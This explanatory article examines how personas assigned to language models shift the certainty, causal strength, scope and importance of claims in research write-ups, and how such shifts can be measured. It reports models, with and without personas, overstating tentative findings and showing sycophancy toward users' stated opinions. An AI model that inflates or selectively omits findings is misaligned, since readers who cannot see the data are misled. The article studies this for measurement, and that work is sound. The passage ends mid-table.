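# How author personas change the strength of claims written by language models

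## Claim strength, personas and the same-results comparison

Users and developers often set a language model's voice by giving it a persona, a role or character such as a cautious statistician, an industry researcher or a named scientist. A persona given to a model that is writing up research findings is an author persona. It will obviously affect the tone of the write-up. It is harder to tell whether it also affects the strength of the claims, which matters more because most readers never see the data behind a finding.

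Take an invented study. Researchers measure the blood pressure of 2,400 office workers in one city and ask how they travel to work. The walkers' systolic pressure (the upper figure in a reading) averages 3 mmHg lower than the drivers', with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 5, after adjustment for age, sex and smoking. The researchers did not assign anyone to walk or drive. They only observed. A neutral author might write:

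> Among 2,400 office workers in one city, those who walked to work had systolic blood pressure 3 mmHg lower on average than those who drove (95% CI 1 to 5). The study was observational, so it cannot show whether walking caused the difference.

An enthusiastic author, with the same results on the desk:

> Walking to work lowers blood pressure. Our study of 2,400 people reveals a striking 3 mmHg drop (95% CI 1 to 5) and puts a powerful weapon against heart disease within everyone's reach.

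And an over-cautious one:

> In this sample of 2,400 office workers, walkers may possibly have had somewhat lower systolic pressure than drivers (3 mmHg, 95% CI 1 to 5), but it remains unclear whether the two groups differ at all, and readers should draw no conclusion.

All three versions would pass a check of their figures alone. But the enthusiastic version presents a difference between groups as a causal effect, and its word "drop" suggests that people's blood pressure fell, although the researchers measured each person only once. The over-cautious version is right to doubt the cause, but it disregards decent evidence that the groups differ, since the interval excludes zero.

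### Five dimensions of claim strength

Claim strength is how much a sentence commits its author to. It has five dimensions, and the walking study touches all of them.

| Dimension | What the author commits to | Stronger wording | Weaker wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | How sure the finding is | "reveals" | "may possibly" |
| Causation | Whether one thing brings about the other | "lowers" | "had lower pressure than" |
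| Scope | Whom and what the finding covers | "everyone" | "office workers in one city" |
| Size of effect | How large the difference is | "striking" | "somewhat" |
| Importance | What follows from it | "a powerful weapon" | "draw no conclusion" |

Most of this list has a basis in research on science reporting. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) had annotators label findings for causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism (language meant to provoke an emotional reaction). Importance overlaps with sensationalism, but an unemotional sentence can also overstate a finding's importance. Size of effect has its own row because an adjective can exaggerate an effect even when the author has copied the number correctly.

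The dimensions can change in different directions. In one example from Wührl and colleagues, a paper reported that fathers' conversations about weight correlated with dieting or unhealthy weight control among adolescents. The popular version referred to parents and kids in general and said that such talk could cause eating disorders. This broadened the scope and strengthened the causal claim, but it lowered the certainty, since "could" is weaker than the paper's plain statement of a correlation. A single rating of "stronger" or "weaker" would hide most of these changes.

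A claim's position on the certainty dimension depends largely on hedges, which are words or phrases that weaken a commitment. They include modal verbs such as "may" and "could" and reporting verbs such as "suggest" and "appear". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a sentence in which the evidence suggests that X may cause Y with one in which the researchers conclude that X causes Y. The second makes a stronger commitment on the same topic. The paper also distinguishes expressed certainty from two similar properties, factuality (whether the claim is true, however firmly it is worded) and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right).

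An overstatement is a claim stronger than the results support. An understatement is a claim weaker than the results support, so that it hides an established finding or puts it in doubt. Although both definitions compare a claim with the results, much of the measurement compares it with another text for practical reasons. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, define the task as comparing two documents. They grade the strength of the causal claim in a press release and of the one in the paper's abstract, and the release exaggerates, matches or undersells depending on how the two grades compare. This method is workable, but it counts a release that faithfully repeats an inflated abstract as a match.

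### Overstatement by human writers

People inflated scientific findings long before language models did. *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known measurement of this. It covered 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. The study graded causal wording in seven steps, which later researchers condensed to a scale from 0 to 3. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" scores low on that scale, "might increase" scores higher, and an unqualified "increases" scores highest.

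Among the press releases about correlational research, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the paper did, as did 39% of the news stories. When a press release overstated the causal claim, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis with releases from 2014 and 2015 and found overstated causal claims in 27% of releases and 49% of news stories. These figures probably underestimate how often claims go beyond the evidence, because both teams used the paper as the baseline and, as Sumner and colleagues point out, many papers already exaggerate.

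Press releases, news stories and tweets can weaken a paper's claims as well as strengthen them. Wright and Augenstein assembled 663 pairs of press releases and abstracts, mostly by reusing the annotations from these two projects. The release exaggerated the causal claim in 144 pairs, played it down in 113 and matched the abstract in 406. Wührl and colleagues found a similar pattern for certainty in news stories and tweets, which presented 15% of a paper's certain findings as uncertain and 13% of its uncertain findings as certain. Their annotators agreed only modestly, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

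Careful wording also protects readers less than writers may hope. In *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, Gershman and Ullman (2023) showed people sentences of the form "X is associated with an increased risk of Y", and the participants took them to imply that X causes Y. Claim strength, as defined here, covers only what the author has committed to, and readers often take away a stronger claim.

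### Why the results must stay fixed

When a model with the persona of an industry researcher writes a bold abstract, the abstract alone doesn't show whether the persona made it bold. The results may have been strong, and a cautious statistician might have written much the same thing. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) treat a text Y as depending on its substantive content X (the methods, experiments and results) and a hidden style Z, so scoring Y by itself mixes up the effects of X and Z. They therefore hold X constant, have a model write it up under many personas, and compare the versions.

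A comparison of this kind also needs a version with no persona, because a model may strengthen or weaken a claim without any role to play. Write c(text) for the strength of a text on one dimension. Then:

- baseline drift = c(text written with no persona) − c(source text)
- persona effect = c(text written with the persona) − c(text written with no persona)

A text's total departure from its source is the model's shift without a persona plus the persona's effect. As a hypothetical example, suppose the source scores 2 on a five-point scale of certainty and the model's text scores 3 without a persona. An enthusiastic persona that raises the score to 4 has an effect of +1, which is half of the total inflation. A statistician persona that lowers it to 2 has an effect of −1, which returns the text to the source's level. A persona effect is therefore not an error in itself. Whether it does harm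 depends on how strong the text's claims end up relative to the results.

"All else equal" is hard to achieve here. Models seldom produce the same text twice, so a single pair of outputs could differ by chance, and researchers need to compare many pairs. The persona must also be the only thing that changes. When Qiu and colleagues assign the role of a senior statistician, the same prompt also tells the model to take a conservative tone and avoid broad claims. Any difference in the output is then an effect of the whole prompt, and the job title may have contributed very little to it.

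### Analysis, selection and wording

A persona could alter a research report at three points.

The persona could alter the analysis. A model with an enthusiast persona that analyzes the walking data itself might leave out the adjustment for smoking and get 5 mmHg instead of 3. The sentence reporting 5 mmHg may then accurately describe a biased analysis.

A persona could change which findings an author reports. If the researchers had also measured resting heart rate and found no difference between walkers and drivers, an author could report the blood pressure result and leave out the heart rate result, and every sentence would still match the data.

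A persona could also change the wording of a finding that is already fixed, as when "had lower pressure than" becomes "lowers". Wording is the central question for claim strength. It is useful to separate wording from the analysis and the choice of findings to report, because a check on causal verbs won't catch a missing heart rate result, and neither that check nor a complete list of findings will fix a bad regression.

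Qiu and colleagues had a model write up their own study under three personas. The study included a regression in which papers with bolder abstracts drew more citations and media mentions, while boldness had almost no correlation with reviewers' scores. Writing as a mid-career academic hurt by harsh reviews, the model called the link between boldness and attention an association and warned readers to interpret it "cautiously". Writing as an assistant professor, it ended the abstract by suggesting that style "exerts measurable influence on research visibility". "Influence" is causal language for a correlational result, even with "suggest" in front of it.

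That difference is in wording, but the assistant professor's abstract also differs in what it includes. It omits the finding of no correlation with reviewers' scores, which both other versions report, including the third, by a sleep-deprived PhD student. Fixing the methods and results prevents differences in analysis, but the author can still choose what to mention, especially in an abstract with a word limit. Either difference could be due to chance, since there is only one abstract per persona.

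Selection and wording can be scored separately. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used three language models as judges to flag bias in answers to political questions. The judges flagged selection bias when an answer omitted one side's facts or arguments, and framing bias when its wording favored one side, including by hedging the other side more. Across thirteen models, selection bias rose from 9% of answers to 28% when the user had stated an opinion. The study didn't involve personas, and political answers are very different from a results section, but the distinction would also apply to scientific write-ups.

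### The likeness to sycophancy, and the difference

The effect of a user's opinion on a model's output is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. It is easy to confuse with a persona effect because in both cases something other than the evidence changes the output, and researchers detect both in the same way. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that hold a task fixed and vary only the user's stance, just as the same-results comparison holds the results fixed and varies only the persona.

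Sycophancy and persona effects differ in what prompts the overstatement. A user who writes "I'm convinced that walking cures high blood pressure, please write this up" has shown which answer they want. A developer who assigns the role of an enthusiastic science promoter has given the model a character, and the user may have no opinion at all. The two prompts could produce the same overstated sentence. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule under which sycophancy requires a cue from the user, a shift towards that cue, and a resulting loss of epistemic integrity, which includes grounding in evidence and a fair account of uncertainty. A change in style alone is not enough. Only the first prompt would be a candidate for sycophancy, because the cue in the second comes from the developer. The distinction is less clear when users choose the persona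 themselves, since someone who asks for an enthusiast may be hinting at the answer they hope for.

The last part of that rule is also useful for personas, where a change of manner is harmless until some substance is lost. Measures can fail to distinguish the two. Isley and colleagues had a model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rewrite people's replies to requests for moral advice so that they engaged more openly with the asker's view. The verdict ("you're in the wrong") survived in 97.9% of cases, yet the rewrites scored as markedly more sycophantic on common measures of flattery and validation. Hedging is part of that more open style, so a hedge may signal courtesy rather than doubt about the finding.

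It may not be possible to tell from the output alone whether a model was influenced by its assigned role or by the user's identity. In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) asked six commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, to agree or disagree with policy statements. Some prompts began "I am" followed by a German politician's name and details, and others began "You are". The team expected the assigned role to shift the answers more than the user's identity did, but found no notable difference.

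Fu and colleagues varied both the model's persona and the user's identity or opinion in one design, so they could separate the two influences. In the five models tested with political personas, the choice of persona accounted for roughly 11% to 25% of the variation in where an answer stood on the left-right scale. But having a persona accounted for at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's identity or opinion then moved the model. The study measured political stance, so it doesn't show how much personas change claim strength.

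A persona can still affect how often a model agrees with users. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, tested 275 personas on 13 small open models and found that more agreeable personas agreed with users more often in nine of them. In Llama 3.1 8B the correlation was 0.87. Yet that model's sycophancy score averaged 0.05 across all the personas, against 0.36 with no persona. Almost any persona reduced its sycophancy, but a comparison of only agreeable and disagreeable personas would show just that the agreeable ones were more sycophantic.

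## How to tell a change of style from a misreported result

Most results can be described accurately in more than one way. In the walking study, "walkers had lower blood pressure than drivers", "walking to work was associated with lower blood pressure" and "blood pressure tended to be lower among the walkers" are all fair descriptions of the 3 mmHg difference. A persona that makes a model use one of these instead of another has changed only the style of the report. The results don't support "walking to work lowers blood pressure", which is too strong, or "walking to work was unrelated to blood pressure", which is too weak.

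To tell the two apart, someone who knows the study can decide, for each dimension of claim strength, the strongest and weakest claims that the results support. A text outside that range misreports the result by overstating or understating it. A change within the range is only a change of style, even if it is conspicuous.

The range depends on the study, so a list of safe and unsafe words can't replace it. If the researchers had randomly assigned people to walk or drive and found the same difference, "lowers" would be accurate and "was associated with" would understate the result. The range should be set before anyone involved in setting it reads the model's output, since a fluent abstract can make a generous reading of the data seem natural.

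### Errors and persona effects

A persona can change how strongly a model states a result without making the statement wrong. The statement can also be wrong before any persona is added. If a model writes "lowers" under a neutral prompt when the source supports only a weaker claim, an enthusiast persona will barely strengthen the wording, but both texts misreport the result.

An invented experiment on the walking study shows how to calculate both. It uses Wright and Augenstein's 0 to 3 scale of causal claims.

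| Grade | Type of claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | States that there is no relationship | "Walking to work was unrelated to blood pressure." |
| 1 | Correlation | "Walkers had lower blood pressure than drivers." |
| 2 | Conditional cause | "Walking to work may lower blood pressure." |
| 3 | Cause | "Walking to work lowers blood pressure." |

The researchers only observed the office workers, so the results support grade 1. (Some scientists would defend "may lower" as legitimate speculation. An experiment could allow for that by accepting grades 1 and 2, provided that it did so for every persona.)

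Suppose a model writes up the study 20 times with a neutral prompt, 20 times as an enthusiast and 20 times as a cautious author.

| Prompt | Right | Too strong | Too weak | Overstatement rate | Understatement rate | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 12 | 7 | 1 | 35% | 5% | 40% |
| Enthusiast | 5 | 15 | 0 | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Cautious author | 13 | 2 | 5 | 10% | 25% | 35% |

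Relative to the neutral row, the enthusiast persona raises the overstatement rate by 40 percentage points and lowers the understatement rate by 5. The cautious persona lowers the overstatement rate by 25 points and raises the understatement rate by 20.

The cautious persona mostly replaces overstatements with understatements. Across 20 write-ups, it removes five overstatements and adds four understatements, so one more write-up is accurate. A researcher who counted only overstatements would report that the persona had cut errors from 35% to 10%, and would probably recommend it.

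For the enthusiast, the neutral row suggests that about seven of the fifteen overstatements would have occurred anyway.

Average grades can be misleading here. If every overstatement in the table is a grade 2, the average grade is 1.30 for the neutral prompt, 1.75 for the enthusiast and 0.85 for the cautious author. The two personas shift this average by equal amounts, +0.45 and −0.45, but the enthusiast persona raises the number of wrong write-ups from 8 to 15, while the cautious persona lowers it from 8 to 7. The cautious author's average also looks close to the correct grade of 1 because its overstatements and understatements partly cancel out. It is better to report the rates of overstatement and understatement separately.

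Each prompt had only 20 write-ups, so the gaps in overstatements could be due to chance. According to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, a gap as large as the enthusiast's (15 against 7) would appear in about one in 40 experiments if personas made no difference. A gap as large as the cautious author's (2 against 7) would appear in about one in eight. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that the enthusiast persona inflates causal claims, but weak evidence that the cautious persona has any effect.

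### Instruments that compare texts

People can grade 60 write-ups by hand, but grading thousands requires an automatic tool. Only some of the available tools take the results into account.

Exaggeration detection compares a press release with an abstract. Wright and Augenstein tried two ways of automating it. In one, a model received a sentence from each and judged directly whether the press release exaggerated. In the other, a model graded the causal strength of each sentence separately on a 0 to 3 scale, and they compared the two grades.

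Separate grading worked better, with a best macro-F1 score of 61 against 47 for direct judgment. (Macro-F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, weights each category equally, and has a maximum of 100.) Separate grading had far more training data in that comparison, but it still reached 57 with only 200 graded sentences and 100 labeled pairs. A wrong grade also doesn't always count against it, because the direction of the difference can still be right.

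The models, all based on the 2019 language model RoBERTa, performed worst on direct causal claims, especially when one text said that X causes Y and the other said that it might. They performed best when both texts reported correlations. For the walking study, this weakness is tolerable when counting overstatements, because "may lower" and "lowers" are both too strong, but it is a bigger problem when judging how severe the overstatements are.

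Researchers running persona experiments can easily avoid using an abstract that may overstate the results as their reference. All the write-ups describe the same study, so an expert can decide once which grades the results support, and researchers can compare the classifier's grade for each write-up with that decision. This is a proposal, and anyone who adopts it would need to check the classifier on text written by models, since Wright and Augenstein tested it on text written by people.

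Human graders are also an imperfect standard. Wührl and colleagues asked annotators with at least an undergraduate degree in the relevant field or a closely related one to say what kind of causal relationship a finding described. The annotators' agreement averaged 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The best classifiers the team trained on the resulting labels had macro-F1 scores of 0.58 for causality, 0.56 for certainty and 0.57 for generality, out of 1.

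In the pilot studies, agreement was very low when annotators labeled every dimension of a finding at once, so the team split the work into four separate tasks. Persona experiments should probably split the labeling too, and give each write-up to several graders.

### Instruments that read one sentence at a time

Sentence certainty classifiers use even less information. They estimate how certain a single sentence sounds, without the results or a second text for comparison. A researcher can score a persona's sentence and a neutral sentence separately and take the difference, which seems a natural way to measure the persona's effect on certainty.

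To test whether this works, Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro make small edits to 400 scientific findings, making one version of each sound less certain than the original and another more certain. They scored the originals and edited versions with several classifiers, including one they trained on the certainty labels from Wührl and colleagues. Its scores run from −1 (uncertain) to 1 (certain). The weakened versions scored lower than the originals by a median of 1.03, while the strengthened versions scored higher by a median of only 0.04.

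The classifiers give even hedged claims scores near the maximum. One of them rated the certainty of a finding at 0.997 out of 1 when the verb was "suggested" and 0.999 when the text said "strongly support". GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model, had much the same problem when asked to rate each sentence separately from 0 to 1, so the team switched to a model judge that compares two texts side by side.

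This failure is serious for research on personas because it is lopsided. Researchers who relied on such a classifier would detect a cautious author's hedging but miss much of an enthusiast's exaggeration. They could easily conclude that personas only weaken claims.

Counting hedges is simpler still, but hedges are only part of what determines how certain a sentence sounds. For example, "definitively prove" is stronger than "demonstrate", though neither contains a hedge.

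### RIGOURATE: scoring a claim against its evidence

A tool that checks claims against results needs those results as input. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built one for machine learning papers. It takes a claim from a paper's abstract or introduction, retrieves the relevant evidence from the rest of the paper, and scores how far the claim's wording goes beyond that evidence, from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated).

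The data came from 872 papers submitted to the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences. To avoid contentious cases, the team kept only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score. Eight language models picked out 10,641 claims about the papers' own contributions, then selected the sentences, tables and figures that supported each one, settling disagreements by majority vote. The same models scored each claim for overstatement, first from the paper alone, then with each peer review added. The scores were slightly harsher with the reviews, by 0.028 on average.

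The standard of correctness in this dataset is mostly the average rating from eight language models. Two evaluators with PhD-level expertise checked a sample of 30 claims, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the automatic scores (0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is encouraging, but 30 claims is a small sample for a dataset of this size.

The team then trained smaller models to reproduce the scores. The best was a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that received both text and images. Training raised its concordance with the reference scores from 0.323 to 0.578, compared with 0.493 for GPT-5-mini without special training. Concordance equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical, and it is lower when a model ranks claims correctly but scores them all too high.

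One part of the work is close to a persona experiment. James and colleagues took a claim from a paper about how sentence embeddings (numerical representations of sentences) change during training, and rewrote it by hand at several strengths while keeping the evidence fixed. The trained model gave these scores:

- 0.1 to a version saying that observations "suggest" the movement of embeddings is one of several dynamics at work
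- 0.2 to a version saying that the embedding space moves towards the origin during training
- 0.6 to a version that called the movement "consistent" and said it "clarifies" some regions of the space
- 0.85 to a version that claimed to "formally prove" convergence, for which the evidence contained no proof

The trained model put the versions in the right order when only their wording differed. A persona study needs an instrument that can do this, although this demonstration uses only one paper. The model's average error on the test set was 0.153, larger than the gap between the two mildest versions, so a small persona effect would be detectable only by averaging over many claims.

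The main drawback for persona research is that RIGOURATE's scale stops at "well stated", so an accurate claim and an understated one can both score 0. In the invented experiment, it would detect the fall in the cautious author's overstatements from seven to two, but not the rise in understatements from one to five. Qiu and colleagues tried a similar rating as a baseline, in which a model read an abstract with the paper's methods and results and scored the overclaiming from 1 to 10. That scale also has no score below "no overclaiming".

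| Instrument | What it compares the text with | Does it register stronger wording? | Does it register weaker wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration detection | Another text | Yes, with frequent errors on causal claims | Yes, with the same weakness |
| Sentence certainty classifier | Nothing | Barely | Yes |
| Pairwise certainty judge | Another text | Yes | Yes |
| RIGOURATE | Evidence from the paper | Yes | Only until the claim is accurate |

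None of these four both accounts for the results and detects understatement. To measure both error rates, a persona study still needs a person to set the range of claims the results support. RIGOURATE also can't detect a biased analysis, because it checks a claim only against what the paper reports.

### Separating the role from the tone

A crossed design could separate the effect of a job title such as "senior statistician" from the effect of the conservative tone that Qiu and colleagues requested along with it. It would use four prompts: the job title alone, the tone instruction alone, both, and neither.

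Suppose that 7 of 20 write-ups overstate the finding with neither the job title nor the tone instruction, 6 with the job title alone, 2 with the tone instruction alone and 2 with both. Then the tone instruction accounts for nearly all of the reduction, and a developer could remove the job title "statistician" without increasing overstatement. If neither part had much effect alone but the combination did, that would suggest that the job title changes how the model interprets the instruction.

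The full crossed experiment on research write-ups is a proposal, but published studies cover parts of it. Qiu and colleagues tested role and tone in combination. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, tested roles alone, with prompts that consisted only of "You are a" followed by the persona. They measured accuracy, social bias, attitudes and refusals, but not claim strength.

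### Several neutral prompts instead of one

Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a model's output even when the meaning stays the same. An experiment that compares one persona prompt with one neutral prompt therefore can't separate the effect of the persona from the effect of the particular wording.

Luz de Araujo and Roth dealt with this by using many neutral prompts. They tested 162 personas on seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and compared them with 30 neutral personas ("helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it written by GPT-4). They also ran the models with no persona. Since the models always chose the most probable next word, differences among the paraphrases must have come mainly from the wording of the prompt rather than random sampling.

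Results varied more across the 162 personas than across the neutral ones in every kind of test. On a set of questions about popular misconceptions, GPT-3.5's best and worst personas were 38.56 percentage points apart. Results with the neutral personas were mostly close to the result with no persona.

The study also gave the models questionnaires on seven attitudes, such as altruism and traditionalism, which made 49 combinations of model and attitude. The choice among the 162 personas had a statistically significant effect in 44 of these, and the choice among paraphrases of "helpful assistant" had one in 35. The real personas differed from the paraphrases in the size of the variation. Judged by significance alone, "helpful assistant" and its synonyms would seem to be different characters with different values. A persona effect on claim strength should therefore also be compared with the spread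 among neutral prompts.

GPT-3.5 rated a set of tweets as more racist when given neutral personas than when given no persona. A neutral persona and no persona are evidently different baselines, and an experiment should run both.

A test should also word the persona in several ways. Gemma 7B refused to answer 28.73% of the time when assigned the persona of a "black person" and 3.00% of the time when assigned that of an "african-american person", two descriptions that overlap heavily in an American context. If near-synonyms can differ that much, a result for "senior statistician" may not hold for "experienced biostatistician".

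### Length and order

A writer who is short of space may cut hedges first. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than their sources. If a model writes shorter abstracts with an enthusiast persona, some of their apparent boldness may come from their length.

Studies can control for length in two ways. Qiu and colleagues had every persona write an abstract within 15 words of the original's length. Belem and colleagues let length vary, then repeated their analysis using only rewrites that differed in length from the source by at most one word. The shifts in certainty persisted, so length explained only part of them.

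A cautious author may need an extra sentence to state a limitation, and a strict word limit forces that author to drop either the limitation or a finding. It makes sense to run the experiment both with and without the limit, because users will often set none.

The order in which a model judge reads two texts can change its verdict. Belem and colleagues showed their judge, GPT-5.4 mini, each pair twice with the order reversed. On scientific findings, the two verdicts conflicted for 7% to 18% of pairs, depending on the task and on which model had written the text. The judge tended to reason more thoroughly about whichever text came second, and sometimes detected a hedge there that it had missed when the same text came first. If an experimenter always put the persona's text second, this bias could be mistaken for a persona effect. Belem and colleagues counted conflicting verdicts as ties, a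 cautious but sensible solution.

### Matching claims and counting caveats

A model writing as a persona may leave out some of the findings in an abstract. If a neutral abstract reports one firm result and one tentative result, and the persona's abstract reports only the firm one, the average certainty goes up even if the firm result is worded the same way in both.

The solution is to match the claims before comparing them. Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, argued that the usual fact-checking, which labels a claim true or false, misses the subtle shifts common in science reporting. He proposed instead finding texts that discuss the same information, then measuring how that information has changed.

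Matching claims is difficult because shared vocabulary can mislead. Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, assembled 6,000 pairs of findings from papers, news stories and tweets. People rated 3,600 of the pairs from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (completely the same), and an automatic rule labeled the clear cases. A standard measure of sentence similarity scored two sentences about erythritol, a sweetener, and fat around the waist at 0.88 out of 1. People rated the pair 1, because one sentence described the finding and the other discussed how consistent the results were. Two sentences about antisocial behavior in childhood scored only 0.38 for similarity, but people rated their information 4.4 out of 5.

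Belem and colleagues added a matching step when they moved from single sentences to whole abstracts. For each finding in the source, a model searched the output for a corresponding claim and, if it found one, compared the certainty of the two. They tested this step less thoroughly than their sentence-level judge, so results for whole abstracts deserve less confidence.

Matching also shows what a persona left out. The neutral author wrote that the walking study "cannot show whether walking caused the difference". A model writing as a persona could omit that sentence and change nothing else. No remaining claim would have a higher grade, but the abstract would mislead more readers. James and colleagues told their annotating models to consider missing limitations, but they counted these in the same score as exaggerated wording.

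Another proposal, which would be more informative, is to count caveats separately. Before the experiment, someone lists the caveats that a fair write-up needs. For the walking study, these might be the observational design, the single city and the restriction to office workers. A grader then records whether each caveat is present, weakened or absent in each write-up. Cautious personas may add doubts that the results don't justify, so it would be worth counting those too.

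### Asking readers what they conclude

All of these methods measure text, but a misreported result does harm through what readers believe afterwards. The human studies behind two of the instruments don't settle whether differences in the text change those beliefs. Belem and colleagues asked people which of two texts sounded more confident, and Qiu and colleagues asked which of two abstracts made stronger claims. A reader could answer either question correctly and still draw the same conclusion from both texts, in which case the difference would be only one of style.

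A reader test would ask about the conclusions directly. Each participant would read one version of the walking study, without seeing the others, and then answer questions such as these:

- Effect: If 100 drivers started walking to work, what would happen to their average blood pressure, and by how much?
- Certainty: How likely is it that a second study of the same kind would also find lower blood pressure among walkers?
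- Population: Does the finding apply to office workers in this city, to all office workers, or to all adults?

Giving each person only one version matters because someone who sees two side by side will notice differences in tone that ordinary readers can't.

The answers, like the texts, need to be compared with both the results and the answers of people who read the neutral version. The results don't show what would happen if drivers started walking. The second comparison is essential because people infer causes even from the phrase "is associated with", as Gershman and Ullman showed. Suppose that 50% of those who read the neutral version expect the drivers' blood pressure to fall, and 80% of those who read the enthusiast's version do. The persona accounts for the 30-point difference. The remaining 50 points come from a misunderstanding that accurate wording didn't prevent, and only an explicit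 caveat might reduce it.

A reader test can correct the text scores in either direction. Two write-ups may both have grade 1 for causation, but if one calls the difference "striking", its readers may guess 10 mmHg instead of 3, which the causal scale would not detect. Or a model judge may rate one abstract as clearly bolder than another even though readers of both give the same answers. That would be good evidence that the persona had changed only the style.

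"The same answers" needs a definition in advance, such as a gap of less than five percentage points. A study with 30 readers per version could easily miss a real difference, so a non-significant result would not show that the two versions are equivalent. Detecting a five-point gap would take thousands of readers, which is too expensive to repeat for every persona and model. It is more realistic to run the test on a small set of write-ups and check which of the automatic scores best predicts what readers conclude.

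## What models do to claims when no persona is given

Models change the strength of claims even without a persona. In most experiments so far, they made findings sound more certain or more widely applicable than the source did. There are clear exceptions, and the direction of the change depends on both the task and the model. Researchers testing personas therefore have to measure this baseline change in their own experiment rather than take it from another study.

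### Certainty in rewritten findings

The most detailed measurements of certainty come from Belem and colleagues. They used 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which they picked for their uncertain wording. Five models paraphrased both sets. The models also rewrote the scientific findings as reporting for The New York Times and put the X-ray sentences into simpler language.

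The pairwise judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each output with its source on a five-point scale whose midpoint was "no clear difference". Certainty distortion is the share of outputs that the judge placed anywhere other than the midpoint, so a slight shift counts as much as a large one.

To check the judge, 129 people rated 240 of the pairs. They agreed with one another only weakly (0.25 out of 1). On average, one person's ratings correlated at 0.34 with the mean of the other people's ratings, while the judge's correlated at 0.47. The judge therefore predicts the typical reader's impression better than a single reader does, though the correlation is still moderate.

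The judge also sometimes reports a shift in certainty where there is none. In an earlier trial, a simpler version of it compared 100 pairs that were supposed to be equally certain and reported a shift in 13. Some of the distortion in the main results is probably noise of this kind.

| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as New York Times reporting | X-ray sentence, paraphrased | X-ray sentence, simplified |
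|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

The rates for scientific findings are all far above 13%, even for plain paraphrasing. The rates for X-ray sentences are lower, and GPT-5.4 nano's rate for simplified sentences is no higher than the judge's false-alarm rate in the trial. Most of the shifts are also small. When Belem and colleagues counted only the shifts that the judge classified as clear, distortion in the New York Times rewrites fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%.

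A difference in prompts could account for some of the gap between scientific findings and X-ray sentences. The prompt for paraphrasing findings told the models to avoid copying phrases from the source, and the prompt for X-ray sentences didn't. A model that has to replace "may" or "suggests" has more chances to change the certainty of a claim.

### The New York Times prompt

The news task comes closest to a persona experiment because its prompt begins "Imagine you are a New York Times journalist". But the prompt also changes the genre and the audience, and the paraphrasing prompt has its own rule against copying, so the persona is only one of several differences between the two tasks.

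Averaged over the five models, the news prompt raised the share of findings that came out more certain from 26.7% to 39.7%. The share that came out less certain, calculated by subtraction, stayed at about 24%.

In one source sentence, studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can make a non-regenerating amputation wound regenerate. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed this to "Scientists have discovered", and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote something very similar. GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence that". It tends to keep the source's verbs, which may explain why the news prompt changed its distortion rate by only 6.8 points, compared with 26.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

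Human journalists also change the certainty of claims. Belem and colleagues ran the same judge on news sentences that people had written about the same findings, and it detected a shift in 23.9% of them, about half the lowest rate among the five models. The comparison is uncontrolled, because the journalists weren't told to rewrite one isolated sentence, as the models were, and may have had the full paper, an interview or an editor's request to work from. The figure makes it less likely that the models were simply reproducing the average habits of science journalism, but it doesn't show that a journalist would do better than a model on the same task.

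### The direction of the change

On scientific findings, three of the five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B) raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B were roughly balanced. On X-ray sentences, four of the five models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, and Llama 3.3 70B did the opposite.

Models strengthen tentative findings most often. Belem and colleagues ranked the source sentences by certainty and compared the top and bottom quarters. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened between 50% and 75% of the least certain findings, while weakening 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Lack of room can't explain this imbalance, because a very confident sentence has as much room to be weakened as a very tentative one has to be strengthened.

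The results for larger models make the pattern less clear. Belem and colleagues repeated the news task with bigger versions of three of the models and reported how many findings changed and how many became more certain. The difference is the share that became less certain.

| Model | Changed | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% |
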